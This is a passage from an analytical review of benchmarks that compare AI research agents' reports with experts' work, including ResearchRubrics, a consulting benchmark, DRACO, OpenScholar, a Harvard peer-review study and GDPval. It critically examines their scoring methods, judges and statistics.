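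A longer report could score higher because it contains more analysis or simply because it is longer. To separate these explanations, the team lengthened each of 30 reports by 40% with irrelevant text from another kind of research. Scores rose by a net 1.1 points under one judge and 0.8 under the other, which is within the range of chance. Repeating paragraphs had no detectable effect either.

With so few reports, the test can rule out only gains of more than about 3 points. Its padding was also easy to spot. An agent padding a report is more likely to write vague sentences about the right subject, such as a paragraph on the importance of competitive advantage that never names an advantage, and the team didn't test that.

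When Wang and colleagues removed every passage that answered a chosen question, that question's average score fell from 0.64 to 0.21 under the DeepSeek judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 under Luna. Scores for questions that didn't rely on the deleted passages hardly changed. This is good evidence that the completeness score depends on the analysis in a report and not just on the judge's overall impression of it.

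### One person's check

The first author, a graduate student in finance who helped design the method, did the only human check. This author agreed with the DeepSeek judge on 74.3% of decisions and with Luna on 71.7%. The sample was deliberately difficult, with the two judges having disagreed on a third of the decisions. Adjusting for this raises the estimated agreement to about 81% and 78%.

The author agreed with the judges 91% of the time when both said that a report met a checkpoint, but only 78% of the time when both said that it didn't. The judges may therefore be missing some analysis that is present, which would make the agents' scores too low.

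RubricAtlas also checked 297 of the links between analysts' original questions and the atlas's versions. About 78% were faithful, 15% were partly right and 7% were wrong. Such errors could move the 54% coverage figure up or down, because a wrong link credits a report with a question its analyst never asked, and a missed link leaves out one the analyst did ask.

The last check tested whether more complete reports are better. The author compared 20 pairs of reports on the same tasks and had a preference in 13 of them. The preferred report had the higher completeness score in eight of those 13, only slightly more than the six or seven expected by chance.

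## ResearchRubrics and a consulting benchmark: criteria written by specialists

People can also write the criteria for a task without starting from a finished report. In *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best agents of late 2025 earned under 68% of the available marks. In a consulting benchmark from May 2026, only 13 to 16% of each agent's reports were good enough to accept. Neither study scored a report by a human, so the results measure how far agents fall short of an ideal report. A professional might have fallen just as far short.

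### How ResearchRubrics marks a report

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the company Scale AI, collected 101 research tasks on subjects from business planning and history to consumer purchases. One person drafted each task and its criteria, a second returned the draft for revision until it was satisfactory, and a third made the final changes. This produced 2,593 criteria, about 26 per task, and no AI model helped write them. The project took more than 2,800 hours of human work.

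Sharma and colleagues use "expert" to mean someone with a strong background in science or technology who is good at designing tasks. The writers chose subjects they were familiar with, so an engineer who knows some history may have written the criteria for a history task.

Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, and negative weights are for faults. An AI judge gives 1 if the report satisfies a criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't:

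score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

The paper illustrates this with three criteria from a task about whether social media has done society more good or harm:

| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers at least five areas of society | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Mentions laws or regulation in at least one area | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes sweeping claims without citations | −4 | 0.5 | −2 |

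The report earns 3 points out of a possible 8, or 37.5%. Sharma and colleagues also tried strict grading, which treats "partly" as "no". In this example the penalty then disappears and the score rises to 62.5%. Strict grading usually lowers scores, though, because most criteria reward something:

| Agent (2025) | With partial credit | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| OpenAI | 66.4 | 59.7 |
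| Perplexity | 56.6 | 48.7 |

The judges agreed with people much less when grading allowed partial credit. Their macro F1 score, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.72 to 0.76 with strict grading and 0.53 to 0.57 with partial credit. Some of that drop is expected because partial credit adds a third possible mark, and random guessing would score about 0.50 with two equally common marks but 0.33 with three. The actual drop is slightly larger than that, so the strict scores are probably more reliable.

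Length may explain part of Perplexity's lower score. Its reports averaged about 1,800 words, compared with 6,300 for OpenAI's agent and 7,500 for Gemini. In the first version of *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), longer reports from Gemini and OpenAI tended to score somewhat higher, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score.

### Synthesis and unstated requirements

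Some criteria test synthesis directly. For example, a report summarizing several studies of renewable energy has to identify trends across them. Other criteria are implicit, meaning they cover things an informed reader would expect without asking, such as the side effects of a medical treatment.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that agents are weakest in these two areas. Implicit criteria made up 45 to 49% of the criteria that an agent failed in an average task, and synthesis criteria made up 25 to 29%. (The paper's text gives 45–50% for the two together, but its chart shows about that much for implicit criteria alone.)

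These percentages are shares of all failures, so they depend on how many criteria of each kind there are. Implicit criteria make up 39% of the rubric, so they would account for about 39% of failures even if agents failed every kind of criterion at the same rate. Their actual share of 45 to 49% suggests that agents are only moderately weaker on implicit criteria.

The evidence on synthesis is harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't give the share of synthesis criteria that agents failed. Synthesis criteria make up 16% of the total and 25 to 29% of the failures, but each category's share of failures is averaged over only the tasks that include that category, which inflates the figures for all the small categories. Criteria about following instructions, for instance, make up 6% of the total and 13 to 21% of the failures, so the same comparison would make agents look worse at following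 instructions than at synthesis.

Criteria weighted 4 or 5, positive or negative, are mandatory, and the rest are optional. In most categories, more of the failures came from mandatory criteria, but for implicit requirements, more came from optional ones. Sharma and colleagues take this to mean that agents cover the basics a reader would expect but miss the finer points that distinguish professional work.

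### How scores change with difficulty

Sharma and colleagues rated every task on three axes:

- Conceptual breadth is the range of topics involved. A simple task stays within one domain, and a task rated high needs more than five sources or combines unrelated domains.
- Logical nesting is the number of reasoning steps that depend on one another, from one (shallow) to four or more (deep).
- Exploration is how much the request leaves open. "I want to change careers" is high because the agent has to work out what the person is looking for.

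The scores with partial credit, from the easiest level to the hardest, were:

| Axis | Gemini | OpenAI | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual breadth | 70.1 → 63.7 | 66.8 → 60.3 | 58.1 → 57.8 |
| Logical nesting | 71.9 → 66.1 | 69.1 → 64.9 | 59.3 → 55.9 |
| Exploration | 71.2 → 63.0 | 69.8 → 64.9 | 55.5 → 56.7 |

The agents scored 3 to 6 points lower on deep tasks than on shallow ones, and most of that loss had already occurred at the intermediate level of two or three steps. These scores don't support the "sharp drops" that the paper describes on problems with many steps, or the "universal performance collapse" that its first version describes on tasks with more than four steps. Gemini and OpenAI's agent also both lost more points on breadth than on nesting, although the paper says breadth matters less.

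Only 13 tasks have high breadth and 17 have high exploration, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The levels also aren't strictly comparable, because every task has its own rubric. A rubric writer who knows that a question is hard may require less of the answer, which would hide some of the difficulty. If people had done the same tasks, their scores would show how much harder the deep ones are.

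### An ideal report and a human report

The writers were told to specify what "an ideal response should include". That is a reasonable way to set a standard, but an ideal report can contain more than any one person would write. Suppose a finance officer, an engineer and a disability adviser write a joint rubric for the report on electric buses. The finance officer asks for borrowing costs, the engineer for battery wear and the adviser for ramp designs. Each of them could write a good report and still lose marks on the criteria the other two added.

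Human scores on such a rubric could be high or low. People far outscored the best system in MM-ReportBench, but a typical analyst's report covered only about half of the questions in RubricAtlas. If people would score high on ResearchRubrics, most of Gemini's shortfall is a gap between agents and people, but if they would meet only about half of the criteria, Gemini may already be ahead of them.

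Knowing about the shortfall still helps someone decide whether to rely on an agent, though it does not show that experts write better reports. A patient needs to know about a treatment's side effects, so a report that leaves them out is deficient even if many doctors would have left them out too.

Newer models haven't clearly moved closer to the ideal. In *Dr.Credit* (September 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues gave several models only two tools, one to search and one to open pages. Kimi K3 scored 58.0 on ResearchRubrics, GPT-5.6-luna 56.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 51.5. All three scores are below the strict scores of Gemini and OpenAI's agent from 2025. Opus 5 had already succeeded Opus 4.8 by July, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

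This doesn't mean agents have got worse, because the 2025 agents were complete commercial products with much more elaborate software. Training can also raise the score a lot without a larger model. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model with 8 billion parameters, rewarding it whenever a search or a page added new support for a criterion in its training tasks. It scored 50.3 on ResearchRubrics, compared with 33.0 for the same base model without this training.

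### Consulting tasks with traps in the files

The second benchmark, from *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), has 70 tasks. Subject experts in management consulting wrote them, and someone with more than 15 years in the industry vetted them. Each task comes with two to four files from an imaginary client. Claude Opus 4.6 with web search, OpenAI's o3 agent and the Gemini 3.1 Pro agent each did all 70 tasks, producing 210 responses.

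The tasks contain deliberate traps. Some imitate ordinary human error, such as tables in different units or a footnote that contradicts the main text. Others involve a calculation in which the first plausible number is wrong.

In one task, a telecom company wants to know how its call center compares with the best in the industry. Its calls take 6.8 minutes on average, and the benchmark on one slide is 5.5. According to a footnote in another file, 5.5 leaves out training, coaching and complex calls, and the true benchmark is 6.2. An agent that misses the footnote reports a gap of 1.3 minutes, more than twice the real gap of 0.6.

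The task is a good test of careful reading but a poor test of judgment, because the request already contains the answer key's recommendation. It requires the agent to end with a specific sentence that names AI call routing and real-time coaching as the top priority.

### A freight decision worked through

In another task, a fashion company ships 4,500 containers a year from Shenzhen to Rotterdam. It can sign a fixed contract at $2,200 per container or pay the spot price of $1,100 plus fuel. Each container takes 1.8 tons of fuel, or 8,100 tons in total. The company's policy file lists a fuel price of $400 a ton, but this is only a placeholder, and the policy requires the current market price. The trap is to use the placeholder:

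| | Fuel at $400 | Fuel at $620 |
|---|---|---|
| Spot price without fuel | $4.95 million | $4.95 million |
| Fuel | $3.24 million | $5.02 million |
| Total on the spot market | $8.19 million | $9.97 million |
| Fixed contract | $9.90 million | $9.90 million |
| Cheaper option | Spot market | Fixed contract |

According to Asthana and colleagues, several agents used a figure of $400, which led them to recommend the spot market and underestimate its cost by almost $1.8 million.

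However, the answer key's recommendation is wrong for part of its own price range. The two options cost the same when fuel is about $611 a ton, and the key gives a mid-2026 price of around $600 to $650. At $600, the spot market is cheaper, at $9.81 million. The key allows any spot total between $9.6 million and $10.5 million but lists the fixed contract as the right choice, assuming that fuel costs more than about $612. An agent that found a live price of $605 and did all the arithmetic correctly could therefore be marked wrong.

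Even at $620, the difference is less than 1% of the cost. An experienced consultant might say the prices are practically equal and recommend the fixed contract because it protects the client if fuel prices rise. This reasoning comes closer to analytical depth than looking up the right price does, but it can't earn points from the checks on the totals and the final decision.

### From checks and grades to a decision

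Each response goes through two kinds of marking. The first is a list of factual checks, about 15 per task, which the response either passes or fails. For the second, a former consultant from a major strategy or accounting firm grades it from 0 to 3 on five criteria:

- data integrity: whether the facts, numbers and citations are accurate
- analytical rigor: whether the reasoning is sound and deep enough
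- relevance and focus
- execution precision: whether the calculations and other operations are correct
- format and deliverability: whether a client could use the result

The combined score gives the two kinds of marking equal weight:

score = 0.5 × percentage of checks passed + 0.5 × (average grade / 3) × 100

If any of the five grades is 0, the whole score becomes 0. Acceptance is decided separately and requires passing at least 80% of the checks, with an average grade of at least 2.5 and no zeros.

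Suppose an agent falls for the $400 trap in an otherwise good freight report. The report passes 12 of 15 checks (80%), and a grader gives it 2 for data, 2 for rigor, 3 for relevance, 1 for execution and 3 for format (these marks are invented). The average grade is 2.2, so the score is 40 + 36.7 = 76.7. That is well above any agent's average, even though the client would get the wrong advice. If the grader gives 0 for execution instead of 1, the score falls to 0. Acceptance is a better measure here because the report fails with either grade.

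A single grade can therefore matter a lot, and only one person graded each response. A second consultant reviewed the grades but didn't grade the responses independently, so the study has no figure for how often two graders would agree.

### A different leader on different measures

| Measure | o3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks passed | 60.2% | 48.6% | 58.2% |
| Average grade (0–3) | 1.89 | 1.55 | 1.68 |
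| Combined score | 61.4 | 38.5 | 52.6 |
| Combined score without the zero rule | 61.5 | 50.2 | 57.2 |
| Responses with at least one 0 | 10.0% | 41.4% | 30.0% |
| Tasks won (ties shared) | 24.8 | 18.8 | 26.3 |
| Responses accepted | 15.7% | 12.9% | 12.9% |

Of the 210 responses, 29 were accepted. No agent succeeded on 45 of the 70 tasks, and there was no task on which all three succeeded. The differences in acceptance between agents could easily be due to chance. In combined score, only o3's lead over Claude is statistically significant.

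o3 has the best combined score, but Gemini won slightly more tasks. Claude was best on tasks where the agent had to work out for itself which intermediate quantities to calculate, with 65.0 to o3's 46.7 and Gemini's 19.5. On tasks with a strict output format, Claude scored 12.8 and Gemini 68.0.

Much of o3's overall lead comes from avoiding zeros. Among responses without any zeros, the combined score averages 75 for Gemini, 68 for o3 and 66 for Claude. Asthana and colleagues count seven o3 responses with a zero, and seven zeros for o3 on each of the five criteria, so those seven responses must have scored 0 on everything. This suggests the opposite of their claim that o3 fails "proportionally rather than catastrophically". Claude had 29 responses with a zero, but only about two zeros in each.

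Some of these failures have little to do with consulting, and better software could fix them without any improvement in the agents' reasoning. An AI classifier that sorted the graders' comments found 27 tasks on which Claude hadn't read the client's files, compared with 3 for o3 and 4 for Gemini. Claude was a general model with web search, while the other two were dedicated research agents. Gemini sometimes crashed while writing code to produce a Word document.

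All three agents scored lower on execution than on analytical rigor. Their averages ranged from 1.57 to 1.77 for analytical rigor, where 2 means acceptable, and from 1.17 to 1.53 for execution. They were more likely to get a calculation wrong than to reason badly about what to calculate, though graders may find a wrong number easier to spot than a weak argument.

Nobody gave the tasks to consultants to see how many of their answers would pass. Each task has an "expert test", but this only describes what the task's author thinks a competent consultant would do. In practice, a consultant in a hurry might also miss a footnote, and a colleague would usually check the work before a client saw it. All three agents date from early 2026 or before, so they are no longer current.

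### DRACO's scores for breadth and depth

*DRACO*, from February 2026, has 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity's research agent. Perplexity made the benchmark and sells one of the systems tested. Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, developed the criteria with help from an AI model. Here too, nobody scored a human report.

On average, 8.6 of the 39 criteria per task concern breadth and depth of analysis, which includes synthesis across sources, trade-offs and practical guidance. Because these are all in one category, the scores can't show whether an agent covers many topics superficially or a few in depth:

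| System | Breadth and depth | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (with Opus 4.5) | 73.1 | 62.9 |
| Perplexity (with Opus 4.6) | 66.0 | 67.9 |
| Gemini | 59.9 | 54.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.3 | 57.9 |
| OpenAI (o3) | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.7 | 46.7 |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 scored much lower on analysis than on facts. When it ran inside Perplexity's agent, its analysis score was 73.1 instead of 35.7, the highest of all. A low analysis score may therefore reflect the software and instructions around a model more than a limit on its reasoning.

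Perplexity's first place is less impressive than it would be in an independent test, because the company chose the tasks from its own users' requests. But another rule worked against Perplexity. The specialists had to revise a task or its rubric if Perplexity's agent scored above 90%, which happened with about 45% of the tasks. The agent was therefore bound to fall short, just as the expert articles in DeepResearch Bench II were bound to do well.

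How far the reports fall short of the ideal also depends heavily on the judge. The same reports from Perplexity's agent with Opus 4.6 scored 75.5 out of 100 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, 70.5 with Gemini 3 Pro and 50.4 with GPT-5.2.

Later scores are much higher, but they aren't comparable with those in the original paper because Anthropic ran the later tests itself, with Opus 4.6 as the judge. The leaderboard at Steel.dev lists 77.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, 80.4% for Opus 4.8, 83.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 86.4% for its top entry, another Anthropic result. These scores suggest steady progress from one Claude model to the next, and they leave little room for a human expert to score much higher on this rubric.

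## Readers choosing between expert and AI text

Researchers can compare AI and expert texts without defining an ideal report by asking readers to choose between them. In several recent studies, readers chose the AI text more often. Scientists preferred answers from OpenScholar, an AI system for reviewing scientific literature, to experts' answers 70% of the time. Former journal editors preferred Claude's reviews of research papers to paid experts' reviews in 26 of 30 judgments. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals' work 84.9% of the time. However, few of these texts were long research reports, and the editors had not read the papers under review.

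### OpenScholar: answers about the scientific literature

The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington developed OpenScholar, and Asai and colleagues published the study in *Nature* in February 2026. The system searches 45 million open-access papers for passages that bear on a question, then writes an answer with citations. One version uses a small model with 8 billion parameters, and the other uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Sixteen experts at PhD level compared the systems' answers with answers by human specialists, according to UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar*. The paper's abstract, which infoDOCKET (2026) reprints, gives these results:

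| System | How often experts preferred it to the human answer |
|---|---|
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% |
| OpenScholar with the small model | 51% |
| GPT-4o alone | 32% |

GPT-4o lost about two thirds of its comparisons on its own, but won more than two thirds when it ran inside OpenScholar. The model was the same, so the gain must have come from the search and the software around it. DRACO's results for Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar effect.

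Coverage seems to explain much of readers' choices. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* quotes the paper's finding that GPT-4o's own answers "struggled with information coverage". The two versions of OpenScholar also gave longer answers than the experts, averaging 1,447 and 706 words, compared with the experts' 424.

Length can't fully explain readers' preferences, because both AI versions wrote far more than the experts and the one with the small model only tied with them. But if readers give some credit for extra material, length may have hidden weaknesses, and the version with the small model might have lost to the experts at equal length. Length is also hard to separate from coverage, since a longer answer has room for more papers, and readers who want an overview of a field have good reason to prefer broader coverage. An expert's 424-word answer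 may reflect how much the expert was willing to write rather than how much the expert knew.

The difference in length also makes it hard to keep such a test blind. Even with the labels removed, a reader who has seen a few pairs can guess that the long answer comes from the AI.

Readers' preference for an answer also doesn't guarantee that its references are real. Experts preferred GPT-4o's answers in nearly a third of comparisons, even though the model on its own invents citations 78 to 90% of the time, according to UW-Madison Data Science. OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as the experts'. Even so, Asai and colleagues caution that language models can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature (Nature Asia, 2026). Both models they used are now old, so the 70% figure reflects 2024 technology, and a current model in the same software might well do better.

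### The Harvard study: paid experts against Claude

Reviewing a research paper takes some of the same skills as writing a research report, such as spotting a weak inference or noticing what the writer has overlooked. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared 134 reviews by paid experts with reviews of the same papers by Claude Opus 4.8.

The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics comments on a draft before they submit it to a journal. Specialists choose the reviewers, who come from other institutions and are paid well. The service asks them to read the whole paper, write at least one and a half to two pages, and help the author improve it. The study covers all 124 eligible submissions from 2019 to 2026, ten of which had two reviews.

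Claude reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it got the same instructions as the human reviewers and had no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it got a prompt written for the task and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

Three kinds of judge assessed the reviews, but the papers' authors rated only the human ones:

| Judge | What they judged | Result |
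|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 134 pairs of reviews | Preferred Claude's in 132, no consistent choice in 2 |
| Three former journal editors | 10 pairs each, 30 judgments in total | Preferred Claude's in 26 |
| 74 authors of the papers | The human review of their own paper | 65 rated it high or very high quality |

#### GPT-5.5's 132 decisions

GPT-5.5 compared every pair in both orders without being told who wrote each review, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. The tuned version won 132 pairs, and in the other two, reversing the order changed the choice. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out that one of the paper's charts appears to show 134 wins out of 134, a discrepancy the paper doesn't explain. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

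For this ranking, GPT-5.5 read only the reviews. In a later check, it was also given the paper and still preferred Claude's review in at least 132 pairs (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

More figures appear in a Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026). On a scale from 0 to 10, GPT-5.5 gave Claude's reviews an average of 8.7 and the experts' reviews 6.0. It also compared the reviews in up to seven areas, leaving out any that didn't apply to a paper. The two widest gaps were in these areas:

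| Area | Experts | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 4.73 | 9.55 |
| Figures and tables | 2.95 | 7.57 |

Many of the experts lost marks because they wrote nothing about the figures and tables. Claude won every comparison on sources when it had web access, but only 62% when it didn't. Web access may have given it an unfair advantage. An expert who reviewed a draft in 2019 couldn't have recommended an article from 2021, but Claude could have found one unless its searches excluded later work.

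Claude also won every comparison on methods and on identifying weaknesses, which are the core of a reviewer's job, so neglected areas don't explain the whole result. It won 92% of comparisons on each of theory and ideas, framing, and communication.

King and Worthington tested several other explanations. Only 44 of the 134 pairs were close in length, and Claude's reviews won all 44. To test whether GPT-5.5 simply favored AI-style writing, King and Worthington had Claude rewrite all the human reviews in that style while keeping the arguments. The rewritten reviews won no comparisons, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87.

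Given these checks, length and tone are unlikely to be the main causes. The checks can't rule out a bias in GPT-5.5 toward the kinds of points that AI systems raise, because rewriting a review doesn't change its points. This possible bias is one reason to use human judges as well.

#### The editors' 30 judgments

The editors were the only people who chose between the AI and human reviews. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that they didn't know one review in each pair came from an AI model. According to 新智元, one editor chose Claude's review all ten times, and any two editors agreed 80% of the time on average.

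If all three judged the same ten pairs, these figures are enough to reconstruct the vote:

- On seven papers, all three editors preferred Claude's review.
- On two papers, two editors preferred Claude's and one preferred the expert's.
- On one paper, two editors preferred the expert's and one preferred Claude's.

On nine of the ten papers, a majority of readers preferred Claude's text to the expert's. Ten papers is a small sample, so Claude's win rate over many such papers could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

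The editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with one another, a result 新智元 emphasizes, but this follows almost automatically from how often they and GPT-5.5 chose Claude's reviews. If GPT-5.5 chose Claude's review in all ten pairs, an editor agreed with it whenever the editor chose Claude's, which happened 26 times out of 30, or 87%. A judge that always picked the AI review without reading either one would have agreed with the editors just as often.

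The editors also hadn't read the papers, so they could judge whether a criticism was clear and seemed important, but often not whether it was correct. The authors could have judged that much better. Their high ratings show that the reviews competing with Claude's were strong, but they never got to say which review they would have preferred.

#### Errors in the reviews

A separate audit partly makes up for this. A model split the experts' reviews and Claude's matched reviews into claims about the paper, then checked each one against the paper. It marked a claim wrong only if the paper contradicted it, for example if a reviewer complained of missing robustness checks that were in Section 5.

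The audit found errors in 152 of 956 assessments of the experts' claims (15.9%) and in 57 of 1,039 assessments of Claude's (5.5%). About 64% of the human reviews had at least one error, compared with 37% of Claude's. People rechecked 90 of the verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly attributed an error to Claude.

So Claude was not winning by making confident mistakes that the editors couldn't detect. But the audit can't show which review had the better judgment, because a paper rarely contains evidence that could disprove a reviewer's claim that a finding is unimportant or a theory adds nothing new. Another limitation is that the audit covers the matched reviews, while the 132 wins came from the tuned ones.

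#### Objections and other studies of peer review

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects several objections. Nearly all the papers were quantitative, a language model had produced the areas for comparison, and the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. The second objection mainly affects the results within each area. The third is more serious for any claim about depth, because an editor from outside the subject may not recognise that a modest-looking comment undermines the whole paper.

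Another study asked expert scientists to judge each criticism in a review separately, and its results were much closer. GPT-5.2's reviews matched or beat those of the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers, according to prometheus-eval's *CMU Paper Reviewer*. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because GPT-5.2 is an older model than Opus 4.8 and matching the best of several reviewers is harder than beating one reviewer.

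According to the study's abstract, which OpenTrain reproduces, 26% of the issues raised came from AI reviewers alone. But the AI reviewers knew too little about some subfields and were too critical of minor faults. They also repeated one another more than human reviewers did, with an overlap of 21% compared with 3%. A second human review will therefore usually give a journal more new information than a second AI review.

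A test that compares one AI review with one human review can't detect whether AI reviews are similar to one another. Each AI review may look better than the human review it is paired with, even if fifty AI reviews together contain fewer ideas than fifty human ones. Inoshita and colleagues also found that the claims in AI-written school essays were far more alike than those in students' essays.

Earlier studies give mixed results. In *Can AI Replace Human Peer Reviewers?*, Pichappan and Pichappan had five specialists score reviews of 62 conference papers. The human reviews averaged 3.98 and the AI reviews 3.15, and the human reviewers were especially strong in criticising methods. One of the four AI systems was ChatGPT 3.5, which is several generations old. King and Worthington cite two more comparisons from 2026. In one, human reviewers at *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points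 than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were by AI, rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

King and Worthington didn't measure whether Claude's comments led to better papers. They run rapidPeer and disclosed this as a conflict of interest, though the service's own reviewers lost the comparison, which is unlikely to attract customers. As Turner points out, the study also doesn't cover the other purpose of peer review, helping an editor decide what to publish.

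### GDPval: professionals' work in 44 occupations

*GDPval* (2025), from OpenAI, covers a much wider range of work, with tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries. Each task is based on something a professional produced, such as a spreadsheet, presentation or legal document. Other professionals compare a model's version with the human one and record a win, tie or loss.

The comparison was only partly blind. The team removed the models' names from the files but did not change their style, so graders could sometimes guess which model had produced one. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

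In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. Graders particularly liked its formatting and layout. GPT-5 was better at accuracy, calculations and following instructions, and lost mostly because of formatting. The model with the better presentation therefore placed above the more accurate one. A client might also choose the better-presented report and regret it later if the numbers turn out to be wrong.

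Scores have risen a great deal since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives these shares of wins and ties:

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Both Pro versions scored slightly below the standard ones, so differences of one or two points probably mean little. As of October 2026, OpenAI had published no GDPval result for the newer GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes.

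GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% combines wins and ties, so graders preferred the human version in the other 15.1% of comparisons. A model with 80 wins, 5 ties and 15 losses would get the same score as one with 40 wins, 45 ties and 15 losses, even though graders preferred the first model's work twice as often. A tie is as good as a win for someone deciding whether AI can replace a piece of work, but not for someone asking whether the AI or human version is better.

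A GDPval score is hard to interpret without knowing who did the grading. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports win rates judged by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Those rates measure an AI judge's preferences, even though the tasks and the human work come from GDPval. When that model and two other small models compared the same work, any two of them agreed only 72 to 77% of the time.

The overall scores are weak evidence of how well models write research reports, because they combine the work of accountants and news analysts with that of video editors, concierges and estate agents. A model could do very well on schedules and slide decks, do worse than people at analysis, and still score above 80%.

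GDPval also leaves out part of what a good analyst does. OpenAI acknowledges that the tasks are one-shot, so the instructions have to contain everything that matters, and nobody has to build up context or improve a draft in response to comments. On a real job, the council's analyst might ask whether the electric buses have to serve a hilly route, and the answer could change the recommendation.

### Anagent: analyses of scientific tables and figures

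*ANAGENT For Enhancing Scientific Table & Figure Analysis* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) deals with much shorter texts. Its system, Anagent, writes an analysis of a table or figure from a scientific paper, and the human version is the corresponding passage from the paper itself. One agent plans, a second looks up background knowledge, a third writes the draft and a fourth criticises it.

The study's main scores measure how closely the AI text resembles the published passage in wording and meaning. They range from about 26% for an ordinary model to 38% for the best trained version of Anagent. The published passage would score 100% by definition, and an AI analysis that made a different but equally good point would score low. A low score therefore doesn't show that an AI analysis is worse than the scientists' own, or that readers would prefer the scientists' version.

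Guo and colleagues also used two AI judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, to grade consistency, relevance to the request, use of knowledge, format and grounding in the data. Both judges were also among the eight models tested. The other six were open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so even a large human lead would be weak evidence of how experts compare with the best systems of late 2026.

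The human writers had another advantage, because they had usually run the experiment. Someone who knows why a column is in a table can explain it better than an outside reader, human or AI. A fairer test would compare Anagent with another scientist who saw only the table and the surrounding text.

### Why readers and rubrics can disagree

Readers often chose the AI text in these studies, while the analysts at Firm A scored clearly higher than AI on rubrics. The tasks, models and experts all differed, which may be enough to explain the contrast. But readers' preferences can differ from rubric scores even for the same reports. In RubricAtlas, the first author's preferences matched the completeness scores only slightly more often than chance.

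One reason readers can prefer an agent's reports even when an expert's score higher on average is that a preference shows which report was better but not by how much. Suppose an expert scores 60 on each of ten topics. An agent scores 62 on eight of them and 40 on the other two, where it misses something essential. A reader who always picks the higher-scoring report will choose the agent 80% of the time, but the agent's average is 57.6 and the expert's is 60. A client who needs one routine report might reasonably go by the 80%, but a client who must avoid a bad failure should care more about the two topics where the agent scored 40.

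Readers may also have good reasons to prefer the report with the lower score. Imagine that one bus report meets nine of ten criteria in 40 pages but never identifies the most important cost. Another meets six, shows in five pages that the decision depends entirely on the price of electricity at night, and recommends a contract that fixes that price. Many councillors would choose the second report. A rubric could reward finding the decisive factor, but only if its writer thought to include that criterion and gave it enough weight.

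In other cases, grading with a rubric catches errors that readers miss. A councillor who doesn't know what an electric bus costs may prefer a report with the wrong price because it has better charts, but a grader whose rubric states the correct price would notice the error. GDPval's first results suggest that even professionals give considerable weight to presentation.

How well a reader's preference indicates a report's depth therefore depends on what the reader knows and has time to check. Researchers could measure this by having readers choose twice, once after reading the two reports and again after checking a few of the sources behind each main conclusion. In the Harvard study, GPT-5.5 hardly changed its choices when it could see the papers, but the editors didn't get to choose again with the papers in hand.

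## Where agents' reports go wrong between search and conclusion

Synthesis in an agent's report can be weak because the agent never found an important source, found it but reasoned badly about it, or wrote claims that its research doesn't support. Error analyses have found all three problems, in proportions that vary greatly between agents. In about 1,000 reports from 2025, fabricated content was the most common failure, at 19% of the total, followed by too little outside information, at 16%. Better search alone is unlikely to be enough, because agents miss many key facts even when researchers give them the right sources.

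### Separating search from reasoning

The causes are easiest to separate when a question has one short answer. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) sorts an agent's wrong answers by how far the necessary evidence got:

- Retrieval failure: no page with the evidence appears in the search results.
- Selection failure: a page with the evidence appears, but the agent never opens it.
- Synthesis failure: the agent opens the page and still gets the answer wrong.

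In one selection failure, the correct answer was the Taj-ul-Masajid mosque. The search results included three of the four pages with the evidence, but the agent instead opened a list of the largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque".

Some researchers test whether poor search explains the facts missing from long reports by supplying the sources themselves. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) did this for the related-work sections of research papers. The system covered 23 to 27% of the key facts when it used ordinary search services and 35% when it was given all the important references, which still left out nearly two thirds of them.

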